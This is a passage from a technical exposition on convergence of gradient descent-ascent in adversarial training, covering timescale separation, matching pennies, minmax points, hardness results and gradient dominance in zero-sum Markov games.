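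Matching pennies fails the first of these checks. When the victim's policy is fixed at x = 0, every attacker policy does equally well, so the attacker has no unique resting point. As x crosses 0, the attacker's best response jumps between always heads and always tails. The theorem therefore does not apply at x = 0, which is the policy the victim should learn.

Leslie and Collins avoid this by smoothing. Each player maximises its reward plus a small bonus for randomising, weighted by a temperature τ. The bonus makes the best response unique. With an entropy bonus, the attacker's best response in matching pennies is y = tanh(x/τ). At τ = 0.1, the attacker almost always shows heads against a victim at x = 0.4, but only about 55% of the time against one at x = 0.01. The attacker's play approaches 50/50 as the victim's does, so both players can settle. Leslie and Collins prove that players who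 move towards smoothed best responses at different speeds converge with probability 1 in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. The limit is an equilibrium of the smoothed game, which is close to a Nash equilibrium when τ is small.

Their method also converges in Shapley's three-action game, where the equal-speed version can cycle, but they could not prove convergence for two-player games in general. The players don't need to agree on who will be faster, because their speeds will almost certainly differ if each picks at random how quickly its step size shrinks. But a developer who cares only about the victim can't leave the choice of the faster player to chance, as the matching pennies example below shows.

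In machine learning, the idea became widely known through generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network produces synthetic images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. Some developers already gave the discriminator several training steps for each generator step. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gave the two networks separate learning rates, so that the discriminator could learn a new pattern before the generator moved on. This outperformed ordinary GAN training on four image datasets and one text dataset. Heusel and colleagues also gave a proof based on Borkar's theorem, but required only that the discriminator have an attracting point nearby, rather than one it reaches from every starting point. They concluded that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can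 improve by a small change. However, points that attract this kind of training need not be Nash equilibria, as the next section explains.

### Matching pennies at unequal speeds

Without smoothing, matching pennies can be solved exactly for small steps. If the victim's step size is η and the attacker's is ρη, the updates are

x ← x − η · y

y ← y + ρη · x.

In continuous time they become dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = ρx, and the conserved quantity is now ρx² + y²:

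d(ρx² + y²)/dt = 2ρx · (−y) + 2y · ρx = 0.

The orbit is an ellipse that is √ρ times as wide in the attacker's direction as in the victim's. With ρ = 100 and the usual start at (0.4, 0), the conserved quantity ρx² + y² is 16. A full orbit would take y from −4 to 4, but y must stay between −1 and 1. The attacker soon reaches y = 1, where it always plays heads, and stays there while the victim moves steadily towards the fair coin at x = 0. By the time the victim gets there, ρx² + y² has fallen to 1, where it remains. From then on, y still swings between −1 and 1, but x swings only between −1/√ρ and 1/√ρ, or −0.1 and 0.1.

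The table gives approximate figures for simultaneous steps, with the attacker's step size fixed at 0.1. The exploitability values are for the cycle that training eventually settles into.

| Ratio ρ | Victim's step size | Highest victim exploitability in the cycle | Range of the attacker's y | Steps per lap | Steps for the victim to first reach a fair coin from x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 63 | 16 |
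| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | −1 to 1 | 630 | 410 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | −1 to 1 | 6,300 | 40,000 |

A small timescale separation may not reduce the victim's swings. In continuous time from (0.4, 0), if ρ is below 6.25, the attacker never reaches the edge and the victim keeps swinging as far as 0.4. However, each simultaneous step of finite size multiplies ρx² + y² by 1 + ρη², so with such steps the attacker eventually reaches the edge for any ρ.

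The victim's swing shrinks only with the square root of ρ because the attacker responds slowly when the victim is nearly fair. The attacker's gradient is x, which is tiny just after the victim passes the fair coin. The attacker hardly moves at that point, so the victim drifts further towards tails until its bias is large enough to turn the attacker round. At any fixed ratio some overshoot remains, and the cycle continues on a smaller scale. If the ratio keeps growing slowly, as it does under Borkar's conditions, the victim's swing shrinks towards zero.

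Only the slow player, here the victim, benefits from the difference in speed. At every ratio in the table, the attacker still passes through always heads and always tails once per lap, and a victim trained against it at those moments would win every round. The final attacker therefore depends on when training stops, just as the final victim does at equal speeds. For this reason, Daskalakis and colleagues guarantee approximate equilibrium policies only for the slow player. They note that a developer who wants both policies can run training a second time with the roles switched, which roughly doubles the amount of training. A developer who mistakenly made the victim the fast player would get a robust attacker and a victim that swings between the two worst possible policies.

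The same arithmetic applies to an attacker that takes k steps for every victim step. In matching pennies, this is equivalent to setting ρ = k because the attacker's gradient does not change between victim steps. In games where the gradient depends on the attacker's own policy, many small steps are safer than one large step because the attacker can adjust its direction after each one.

The players' relative speed can depend on more than the ratio of their step sizes. Suppose the attacker's program stores a parameter z and plays y = 10z. The gradient with respect to z is ten times the gradient with respect to y, and each change in z moves y ten times as far, so with equal step sizes this attacker behaves like the original at ρ = 100. Heusel and colleagues make a similar point about GANs, where the generator and discriminator disturb each other by different amounts, so even a generator with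 the higher learning rate may disturb the discriminator only slightly. A step-size ratio that works for one pair of networks may therefore be wrong for another.

### The cost of a slow victim

Separation makes the victim more robust by slowing it down, so it needs more training. In the table, each hundredfold increase in ρ cuts the victim's swing to about a tenth. The number of steps the victim needs to reach the fair coin rises about 26-fold between ρ = 1 and ρ = 100, and about a hundredfold between ρ = 100 and ρ = 10,000. At ρ = 10,000 the victim needs about 40,000 steps, and the attacker has nothing left to learn for nearly all of them because it is already playing always heads.

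A developer could instead raise the ratio by enlarging the attacker's steps. With a victim step of 0.001 and an attacker step of 10, ρ is again 10,000, but the victim arrives after about 400 steps and then swings by about 0.011. This works here because the attacker's gradient doesn't depend on y, so a huge step cannot overshoot a peak. In most games, large steps can overshoot, and they also magnify the noise in estimated gradients. Past a certain point, the developer has to slow the victim or give the attacker more steps per round.

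The oracle greatly reduces the number of victim steps but shifts work to the attacker. With a step size of 0.01, the victim gets from 0.4 to the fair coin in 40 steps and then stays within 0.01 of it. Near the fair coin, however, the attacker has to cross from one edge to the other whenever the victim changes sides. With gradient steps of size 0.1 against a victim at x = 0.01, each crossing takes 2,000 attacker steps.

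The step sizes in the theory of Markov games become very small. The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues makes the victim's step size proportional to ε^10.5 and the attacker's to ε^6, where ε is the permitted error (not the attack budget). Halving the error therefore shrinks the victim's step about 1,450-fold and raises the ratio of the attacker's step to the victim's about 23-fold. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these powers and expect that others can improve them, so the figures are a poor guide to what training needs in practice. No single ratio suits every game, although Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove that a finite ratio is enough for convergence near a strict local minmax point.

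## Why a faster attacker does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium in general games

Matching pennies is a differentiable game, in which the players choose continuous parameters and the payoffs are differentiable functions of those parameters. Zero-sum Markov games with direct parameterisation are also differentiable games, as is the contest between the two networks in a GAN. Some machine learning papers write "differential game" instead, but in control theory that term means a game in which the players steer a system whose state follows a differential equation, as when a missile chases an aircraft.

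Most differentiable games lack the round-by-round structure that Shapley's proof needs, and some have no Nash equilibrium. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example of the loss f(x, y) = sin(x + y). The attacker can answer any x with a y that makes the loss 1, and the victim can answer any y with an x that makes it −1, so whoever moves second wins. The game has no local Nash equilibrium either, because both gradients are zero only at the peaks and troughs of the sine. At a peak the victim gains by moving in either direction, and at a trough the attacker does.

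No training method can find a Nash equilibrium in a game that has none. Training with a fast attacker can still converge in such games, and Jin and colleagues identified the points to which it can converge.

### Leader-follower solutions

In adversarial training the developer fixes the victim first and the attacker responds to it, so Jin and colleagues argue that the natural target is a victim with the lowest exploitability Φ(x), paired with a best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, equilibrium. It always exists if f is continuous and the parameters range over closed, bounded sets. Finding it is NP-hard in general, because minimising an arbitrary function of x is already a special case. Gradient methods can only be expected to find a local version, the strict local minmax point. With one parameter per player, the conditions are

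∂f/∂x = 0, ∂f/∂y = 0, f_yy < 0 and f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0.

The condition f_yy < 0 puts the attacker at a strict local maximum. If the victim moves by a small amount, the attacker's best response moves by −f_xy/f_yy times that amount. With this response included, the second derivative of the victim's loss is f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy. The term −f_xy²/f_yy is never negative because f_yy is negative. Given f_yy < 0, a strict local minmax point needs only the whole expression to be positive, while a strict local Nash equilibrium needs f_xx > 0. Every strict local Nash equilibrium is therefore a strict local minmax point, but a strict local minmax point with f_xx ≤ 0 is not a strict local Nash equilibrium.

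The following example has a minmax point that is not a Nash equilibrium:

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/2.

The attacker's best response to x is y = 2x, which gives Φ(x) = −x² + 4x² − 2x² = x². The most robust victim is therefore x = 0, and the attacker's best response to it is y = 0. But (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. If the attacker stayed at 0, the victim's loss would be f(x, 0) = −x², which it could lower by moving in either direction. The victim stays at 0 only because the attacker would respond to any move x with y = 2x, raising the loss to x².

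Continuous GDA with timescale ratio ρ follows

dx/dt = 2x − 2y

dy/dt = ρ(2x − y).

The matrix of coefficients has trace 2 − ρ and determinant 2ρ. The determinant is positive, so the sign of the trace decides whether the pair approaches the origin. At ρ = 1 the pair spirals outwards, growing about elevenfold with each turn around the origin. At ρ = 2 it cycles, and above 2 it converges. Above about 11.7 it converges without spiralling, and for very large ρ the victim approaches zero as fast as it would by descending x² directly.

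When both players update simultaneously in finite steps, the victim's step size must also be small enough. As long as the path still spirals, the upper limit on that step size is (ρ − 2)/(2ρ), which is 0.25 at ρ = 4 and about 0.024 at ρ = 2.1. A ratio just above the threshold therefore works only with very small steps.

Suppose x must lie between −1 and 1 and y between −2 and 2. The victim at x = 0 has an exploitability of 0, the lowest that any single value of x can achieve. But a victim that chooses x = −1 or x = 1 with equal probability has an expected loss of −1 − y²/2, which is at most −1 against every attacker. GDA can't find this better policy because it adjusts a single value of x and can't represent a random choice between two values. In a Markov game the parameters are probabilities, so the victim can learn to randomise.

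### Finite thresholds

Jin and colleagues proved that, as ρ goes to infinity, the points that attract continuous GDA are exactly the strict local minmax points, apart from possible degenerate points where the attacker's curvature is zero in some direction. They also proved that no fixed ratio works for every game. In the example, weakening the last term to −(μ/2)y² changes the threshold to 2/μ, which grows without limit as μ shrinks. At μ = 0.01, the attacker has to learn more than 200 times as fast as the victim.

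Fiez and Ratliff studied points where both gradients are zero and the second derivatives are not degenerate. They showed that such a point attracts GDA at every ratio above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minmax point. The threshold differs between games, and their formula for it uses the second derivatives at the solution, which a developer does not know before training. Strict local Nash equilibria attract continuous GDA at every ratio.

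Their companion theorem concerns points that attract GDA at low ratios without being minmax points. Above some finite ratio, every such point becomes unstable. Reversing the sign of the example gives a case:

f(x, y) = x² − 2xy + y²/2.

Changing the sign of f reverses the direction of both players, so training now converges to (0, 0) when ρ is below 2 and moves away from it when ρ is above 2. At equal speeds the final loss is zero, but the attacker has settled on its worst possible response, because f(0, y) = y²/2. If y can range from −2 to 2, an attacker at either end raises the victim's loss to 2. The victim's best choice in this game is still x = 0, but the developer would report an exploitability of 0 when the true figure is 2. A faster attacker would have moved away from zero and exposed the error.

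The conditions for a strict local minmax point exclude some important solutions. In matching pennies, and at any Markov game equilibrium where both players use all their actions in every state, f_yy is zero, so neither theorem applies to these equilibria. An entropy bonus can make f_yy nonzero. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) similarly finds that, in differentiable games in general, gradient methods can converge to non-degenerate minmax points but often fail to converge to others.

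The most robust victim may not be a stationary point of GDA. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y. If y ranges from −2π to 2π, exploitability is lowest at x = 0, where y = π and y = −π are equally good attacks. The victim's gradient there is 0.2π against y = π and −0.2π against y = −π, so either attack moves the victim away from x = 0. The same kind of tie misled the victim in rock-paper-scissors.

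### How much faster the attacker has to be

If an oracle supplies the attacker's best response, there is no ratio of learning rates to choose. Jin and colleagues proved that if f is smooth and the attacker's response is nearly exact at every step, gradient descent by the victim finds policies where a smoothed version of Φ is nearly flat. For a policy drawn at random from the run, the expected squared gradient of this smoothed function falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, down to a floor set by the oracle's error. Above that floor, halving the gradient takes sixteen times as many steps. The policy may still be a poor local minimum of Φ, but the victim does not keep cycling with a large gradient.

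A gradient-based attacker can stand in for the oracle only if it doesn't get stuck. Theorists often assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality, a relative of the gradient dominance property that Markov games have:

½ |∂f/∂y|² ≥ μ (Φ(x) − f(x, y)) for every x and y, with μ > 0.

The right-hand side is μ times the gap between the attacker's payoff and its best-response payoff, so the gradient can be zero only at a best response. This rules out the flat region where an attacker maximising max(y, 0)² could get stuck. The difficulty of the attacker's problem depends on the condition number κ = ℓ/μ, where ℓ bounds how quickly the gradients of f change. Steep directions limit the attacker's step size to about 1/ℓ, so it needs about κ steps to make real progress in the flattest directions.

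Near a solution, a ratio ρ of order κ is enough for GDA to converge. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker is at a strict local maximum with curvature at least μ, which is a stronger condition than PŁ but only has to hold locally. The paper proves that GDA converges from nearby starting points if ρ is at least 2κ and the steps are small enough, and that any fixed multiple of κ above 1 could replace 2κ. For each κ of at least 2, it also constructs a game in which GDA fails to converge whenever ρ ≤ κ. When κ = 2, this game is the quadratic example above, whose threshold is 2. Once ρ is above 2κ, the number of steps grows in proportion to ρ, so a larger ratio only slows training.

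An earlier proof for games that are strongly concave in y used a ratio of order κ². Li and colleagues compared these choices on random quadratic games with κ = 100. At ρ = 20,000, the loss in one game rose for about 1,000 steps while the attacker caught up and the victim barely moved, then fell. At ρ = 200, both players improved together and training finished sooner. A much smaller ratio was faster still in one game but diverged in another. In their GAN experiments on two image datasets, equal step sizes worked best, and slowing the generator by a factor of 10 or 100 made training slower and the final result worse. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst case for a given κ, because a particular game may need far less separation.

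Under the PŁ inequality alone, a timescale ratio of order κ does not guarantee convergence from arbitrary starting points. Ha (2026) proves in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* that for any fixed ratio below a certain constant times κ², there is a game in which GDA stays away from every stationary point of Φ forever. This holds even with exact gradients, with simultaneous or alternating steps, and with any schedule of non-increasing step sizes fixed in advance. Earlier work showed that a ratio of order κ² is enough, so this order is optimal. At κ = 100, this means a ratio in the tens of thousands rather than the hundreds, up to constants that the theorem leaves unspecified.

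The construction starts from a game that cycles and hides the cycle from the PŁ inequality. The victim has two parameters, x, and the attacker has two, a, with loss √2 x · a. At equal speeds this game rotates like matching pennies. It violates the PŁ inequality because the attacker's best loss is infinite, so Ha subtracts |a|². The exploitability becomes |x|²/2, about as easy to minimise as a function can be, but the new term also damps the rotation and the pair spirals inwards. To cancel the damping, Ha gives the attacker two more parameters, b, and subtracts a penalty:

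f(x, a, b) = √2 x · a − |a|² − ½ |R(a, b)|².

For every a, some b makes the penalty R(a, b) zero, so an attacker at its best response incurs no penalty and the exploitability is still |x|²/2. During training, however, b lags behind, and the penalty's gradient pushes a sideways just enough to sustain the rotation. The victim circles the best policy at a distance of 1. The attacker's gradient is never zero, as the PŁ inequality requires, but a stays a quarter of a lap behind its best response. Training from nearby starting points converges to this cycle. If a developer begins with large steps that would jump over the cycle, Ha can use a further attacker parameter to choose a start from which those steps lead onto it.

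This gives a cycle at equal speeds. The result extends to other ratios because, as noted earlier, storing y as 10z has the same effect as setting ρ = 100. Ha stretches the attacker's parameters by √ρ relative to the victim's, so GDA at ratio ρ behaves like GDA at equal speeds in the original game. The stretching also flattens the attacker's problem and raises κ to about √ρ. GDA can therefore cycle in a game with condition number κ at ratios up to order κ².

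Even at the best ratio, GDA is slow. Let δ be the target size for the gradient of Φ and σ² the variance of the gradient estimates. With ℓ and the starting exploitability held fixed, the number of steps grows in proportion to

κ²/δ² + κ⁴σ²/δ⁴.

When noise dominates, a tenfold increase in κ requires 10,000 times as many steps. A still larger ratio ρ slows the victim further, and with exact gradients the required number of steps grows at least in proportion to ρ. A larger ratio also prolongs the effects of noise. A random error in the attacker's parameters pushes the victim off course, and the victim takes about ρ/κ² times as long to recover as it took to be displaced. Smoothed alternating GDA, which pulls the victim towards a running average of its past positions, needs only about κ/δ² + κ²σ²/δ⁴ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Ha's result covers fixed ratios and non-increasing step sizes,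 so ratios that grow during training or step sizes that rise and fall might do better.

### Cycles that attract

Without the PŁ inequality, a cycle can survive at every ratio. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, add a small term to the matching pennies loss and remove the limits on x and y:

f(x, y) = xy + c(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with c > 0.

The added term pushes the attacker away from y = 0 and pulls it back when |y| exceeds 1. When both players learn at the same speed and c is small, small orbits grow and large ones shrink toward a loop of radius about 1.15. Both gradients are zero only at the origin, in the middle of the loop. Hsieh and colleagues call such a loop a spurious attractor. They prove that if the step sizes are small and shrink at a suitable rate, training that starts near the loop stays near it with probability as close to 1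 as desired. This also holds for the extragradient and optimistic methods, which converge when f is exactly xy. A method's convergence on matching pennies is therefore weak evidence that it will converge on games that differ only slightly.

For unequal speeds, eliminating x from the equations of continuous GDA gives

y″ − ρc(1 − 3y²)y′ + ρy = 0.

This is the van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation, which has an attracting cycle for every positive ρ. Timescale separation reduces the victim's swing but never makes the pair settle. With c = 0.01, x swings by about 1.15 at equal speeds and by about 0.12 at ρ = 100. As ρ goes to infinity, the swing falls to 0.385c, or about 0.004. It does not fall to zero because the attacker climbs to the nearest peak instead of the highest one. When the victim crosses x = 0, the best attack switches from a positive y to a negative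 one, but the attacker stays at the old peak until that peak vanishes at x = −0.385c, and then jumps.

The remaining cycle does little harm to this victim. The victim's exploitability never rises more than about 0.42c above the minimum, although the attacker keeps swinging between roughly −1.15 and 1.15. With a larger c, the old peak would last longer and harm the victim more.

Another example from Hsieh and colleagues has a stable resting point near (0.08, 0.41), surrounded by an unstable cycle and, further out, a stable one. Training that starts outside the unstable cycle never reaches the resting point. The resting point is not a minmax point, although they describe it as desirable. The second derivative of f in the attacker's parameter is about 0.37 there, so the attacker is at a local minimum. As Fiez and Ratliff's theorem predicts, a faster attacker makes the point unstable, in this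 case once ρ exceeds about 1.24.

In *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) try to escape cycles by pulling both players towards running averages of their past positions, with different strengths. Their method escaped the cycles in this example and in three other standard hard cases, but they have no proof that it converges in general games. In this example it converges to the same resting point, where the attacker is at a local minimum, so a method can stop cycling without finding a robust victim.

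Neural networks add another complication because their parameters affect the game only through the probabilities they produce. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies matrix games in which each player adjusts the inputs of a smooth function whose outputs are its strategy. With two actions per player and a mixed equilibrium, continuous GDA at equal speeds follows a closed orbit from any start where both players can reach their equilibrium probabilities. With more actions and sigmoid functions producing the probabilities, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often. When the players use sigmoids and take finite steps, they never get closer to the equilibrium, as measured by the quantity that continuous play conserves.

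Unequal speeds don't break these closed orbits. Take matching pennies, and let each player compute its probability of heads by applying a sigmoid to a single parameter. If p and q are the victim's and attacker's probabilities, continuous GDA at ratio ρ conserves

ρ/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q)).

A victim that starts at 70% heads against a fair attacker therefore swings between 70% and 30% forever, however large ρ is. With direct parameterisation, the swing shrank because the attacker stopped at the edge, "always heads". A sigmoid never reaches that edge, so the attacker's parameter keeps growing while the victim favours heads. The attacker has to undo all that growth before it can switch to tails, and by then the victim has overshot to 30%. So timescale separation can work with one parameterisation of a policy and fail with another.

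The functions can also create false equilibria. Suppose the victim's probability of heads, as a function of its parameters, has a local peak at 40%. Gradient steps that start near this peak can't raise the probability to the 50% that the equilibrium requires. Flokas and colleagues construct functions for which training converges to such false equilibria from a set of starting points with positive probability, in both continuous and discrete time.

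When the game is not zero-sum, training can cycle even if every resting point is a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff, Jordan and Sastry showed this in 2020 for linear-quadratic games, a standard model in control theory where the state changes linearly with the players' actions and each player minimizes its own quadratic cost. They gave conditions under which policy gradient avoids the equilibria, and generated many games that meet those conditions. In simulations, the players settled into cycles, and averaging over a cycle did not give an equilibrium. Linear-quadratic games have states, actions and long-run costs, as Markov games do, so that structure alone does not guarantee convergence.

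### Limits on every method

Some hardness results apply to all algorithms, whatever their timescales. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although the proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game with arbitrary payoffs is one of the hardest problems in the class. It is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD.

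Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding approximate stationary points of min-max problems is PPAD-hard when the constraints are coupled, so that the victim's allowed choices depend on the attacker's. Adversarial training normally has product constraints, which restrict each player's choices independently, and the 2021 result left open whether that case was easier. Bernasconi and Castiglioni showed in 2026 that it is also hard, even when each parameter only has to lie between two fixed limits. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results and another from 2026, which shows that the problem is hard even with quadratic losses. These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that any particular game is hard to solve. But unless every problem in PPAD is easy, no timescale ratio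 can quickly solve every differentiable game. Zero-sum Markov games are an exception because Shapley's iteration shrinks the error by a fixed factor on every pass.

Soleymani and colleagues add a limit that no amount of computing power removes. They consider first-order Nash equilibria, where neither player can improve at a positive rate by a small allowed move. Their game has three parameters per player, each between 0 and 1. In the notation used here,

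f(x, y) = −φ(x) − ½ |x − y|², with φ(x) = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂.

The first-order equilibria all have y = x. They consist of a closed loop along six edges of the cube and an isolated point at its centre. By the theorem, no continuous, deterministic learning rule can both leave all these equilibria fixed and bring every starting point close to the set within some common number of steps.

The proof is topological. If such a rule existed, then after enough steps it would move every policy into a thin neighbourhood of the equilibria while leaving the loop fixed. In the full space of policies, the loop can be shrunk continuously to a point. Applying the rule to every stage of that shrinking would also shrink the loop to a point inside the thin neighbourhood, which is impossible because the neighbourhood around the loop is a ring with a hole. The same impossibility holds for approximate equilibria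 with a small enough error and for all games close enough to this one.

| Covered by the barrier | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Continuous-time gradient play | Randomised methods |
| Projected GDA, including changing step sizes | Methods with discontinuous jumps |
| Extragradient and optimistic methods | Methods that converge to one selected equilibrium |
| Momentum methods | Methods that keep moving along the set of equilibria |

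The entries for extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods assume that the method's memory returns to a fixed state at every equilibrium. A best-response oracle often belongs in the right-hand column because the best response can jump when the victim's policy changes slightly, as in matching pennies.

The barrier concerns attraction to the whole set of equilibria at a uniform speed, so it is less damaging to adversarial training than it may sound. Ordinary gradient descent on a function with two separate valleys also fails this test, because runs that start near the ridge between them can take arbitrarily long to leave it. In Soleymani and colleagues' game, the isolated point alone prevents uniform attraction, since a continuous rule can't split a connected space between two separate pieces.

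A developer needs only one good victim, and in this game training against a fast attacker produces one. The attacker's best response is to copy the victim, so the exploitability is −φ(x). Every point on the loop has an exploitability of 0, the lowest possible, and a victim that descends −φ in small steps reaches the loop from almost every starting point. The barrier does not arise in zero-sum matrix games, because their equilibria form a convex set, which has no holes or separate pieces.

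## Why it works in zero-sum Markov games

In the general games above, an attacker could settle on a lower peak, and training could converge to a point that was not an equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that neither happens in zero-sum Markov games if the attacker is fast enough and the starting states cover the game well. The loss of these games is not convex-concave either, so the proof relies on a different property, which Markov games have and most differentiable games lack.

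### A game with one state

A matrix game can stop being convex-concave as soon as it may last more than one round. Suppose there is a single state, and each pair of actions determines a payment and a probability that the game stops. Let r̄ and s̄ be the average payment and stopping probability per round under the current policies. The victim's expected loss is the payment in this round plus, if the game continues, the same expected loss again:

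f = r̄ + (1 − s̄) f, so f = r̄ / s̄.

This is von Neumann's ratio game, named after his 1945 model of an economy. Both r̄ and s̄ are linear in each player's probabilities, but their ratio usually isn't. Daskalakis and colleagues use the following example.

| | Attacker plays 1 | Attacker plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays 1 | Victim receives 1; game stops with probability 0.3 | Victim pays 0.1; game stops with probability 0.3 |
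| Victim plays 2 | Victim receives 0.1; game stops | No payment; game stops |

If the victim plays action 1 with probability p and the attacker plays action 1 with probability q, the loss is

f(p, q) = (0.1p − 0.1q − pq) / (1 − 0.7p).

Against an attacker that always plays action 1, the victim's loss is −0.1 at p = 0 and −3.33 at p = 1. Convexity would require the loss at p = 0.5 to be at most the average of these, −1.72. It is −0.85, so the loss is not convex in p, because a victim that plays action 2 half the time soon ends a game it is winning. Against an attacker that always plays action 2, the loss is convex in p. The loss is linear in the attacker's strategy here only because the attacker's actions do not affect when the game stops. If they did, the loss could be nonlinear in both players' strategies.

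Although f is curved, a victim facing a fixed attacker can't get stuck in a local minimum above the global one. Along the straight line between any two victim policies, f is one linear function divided by another, so it only rises, only falls or stays constant. This argument fails with several states, because changing the policy in one state affects how much the others matter, but gradient dominance still holds.

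### Gradient dominance

Gradient dominance bounds a player's distance from its best achievable value by the size of its gradient. The derivation starts from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002 for a single player. The lemma also applies to games because a fixed attacker is part of the victim's environment.

Fix the attacker's policy y. Let x be the victim's current policy and x° a best response to y. Imagine a victim that plays x° for the first t rounds and then returns to x. At t = 0 its loss is f(x, y), and as t grows its loss approaches f(x°, y). Adding one more round of x° changes the victim's action in that round only. If the game is then in state s and x° picks action a, the expected remaining loss changes from V(s) to Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the expected loss from s onwards under the current policies, and Q(s, a) is as defined earlier. Adding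 up the changes gives

f(x, y) − f(x°, y) = Σ n°(s) Σ x°(s, a) [V(s) − Q(s, a)].

The first sum is over states and the second over actions, and n°(s) is the expected number of visits to s when the victim plays x°.

Now let g(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a). This is the most the victim could gain by changing a single action in s, and it is never negative. The best response gains at most g(s) per visit, so

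f(x, y) − f(x°, y) ≤ Σ n°(s) g(s) ≤ max over s of [n°(s)/n(s)] · Σ n(s) g(s),

where n(s) is the number of visits under the current policies. The victim's gradient contains the last sum. Its entries are n(s) · Q(s, a), so

Σ n(s) g(s) = max over x̄ of ⟨∇ₓf(x, y), x − x̄⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The right-hand side, G, is the improvement that the gradient predicts for the best allowed move, and it is zero exactly when the victim is at a stationary point. The inequality bounds the distance from a best response by a constant times G. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this for one player in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, and Daskalakis and colleagues proved it for both sides of a Markov game.

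If the constant is finite, a victim with G = 0 is playing a best response. The same holds for the attacker, so every point where both are stationary is a Nash equilibrium. In the quadratic example in the previous section, the origin was stationary, but the victim could have improved its payoff by moving away from it while the attacker stayed fixed. Zero-sum Markov games with a finite constant have no such points, and an attacker training against a fixed victim has no suboptimal local maximum to get stuck at.

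Hidden convexity offers another explanation. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2025) describes the victim by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, instead of by its action probabilities. Against a fixed attacker, the loss of an ordinary Markov game is linear in these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a convex set, so every local minimum is global. If every state has a positive starting probability, each achievable table of frequencies corresponds to one policy, and small changes in one produce small changes in the other. Every local minimum is therefore also global when the loss is written as a function of the policy, even though that function may not be convex.

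Gradient dominance does not prevent cycling. In matching pennies, the loss is linear in each player's policy, so G exactly equals the distance from a best response, yet equal-speed GDA still cycles. Gradient dominance ensures that any stationary point is an equilibrium, but something else has to make the players converge to one, or at least bring the victim close.

### The mismatch coefficient

The constant in the inequality is large if a best response often visits a state that the current policies rarely reach. Suppose a victim starts in one state, moves to a second with probability u, and receives 1 there if it takes the right action, which it does with probability w. Its loss is −uw. At u = w = 0 both partial derivatives are zero, even though the victim could earn 1 by raising both probabilities to 1. Entering the second state gains nothing while the victim takes the wrong action there,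 and it can't learn the right action without entering.

If one episode in ten starts in the second state instead, the loss becomes −(0.9u + 0.1)w. At u = w = 0 the derivative with respect to w is now −0.1, so the victim learns the right action and then has a reason to enter the second state. The inequality holds with equality here. A best response visits the second state once per episode and the current policy visits it 0.1 times on average, so the constant is 10, and 10 × 0.1 = 1 is the amount the victim could gain by switching to a best response.

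The constant changes as the policies change, so the theory replaces it with a bound that holds throughout training. Every state gets at least as many visits as its starting probability, p₀(s), and a game lasts at most 1/ζ rounds on average, where ζ is the minimum stopping probability. Write d(s) for a state's share of all visits. The mismatch coefficient C is the larger of

max over y of min over best responses x of max over s of d(s)/p₀(s)

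and the same expression with the players swapped. The constant in the inequality is then at most C/ζ.

The definition of C counts only best responses. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game that never starts in one of its states, and the players reach that state only if both choose badly. An older measure that covers all pairs of policies is infinite for this game, but C is finite.

No analysis of ordinary policy gradient can drop the coefficient altogether. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with a chain of states that pays a reward only at the far end. Take a chain of about 600 states and a policy that gives the one useful action a probability below a quarter in each. The policy earns at least 75 less than the best one, but its gradient is smaller than 10 to the power −71. Even exact gradients would be useless to such a learner. (Natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient,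 avoids the coefficient in the single-player case.)

For many real games, C is infinite. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, so all other positions have a starting probability of zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. A developer who controls the simulator can start some training episodes from other positions. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the starting distribution used for training can differ from the one the developer cares about. KataGo's developer did something similar by adding positions from a known attack to training, although this covers only positions that somebody already knows about.

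Exploitability Φ is an average over starting states, so a victim can have low exploitability and still be weak from a rare start. Cen and Chi show for one player that changing the starting distribution multiplies the error by at most the largest ratio of new to old probabilities. This bound carries over to exploitability because a single attacker policy does the most damage to the victim from every starting state. If one training episode in 1,000 starts in a certain state, the victim's excess loss from that state can be up to 1,000 times the average excess.

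### What the 2020 theorem promises

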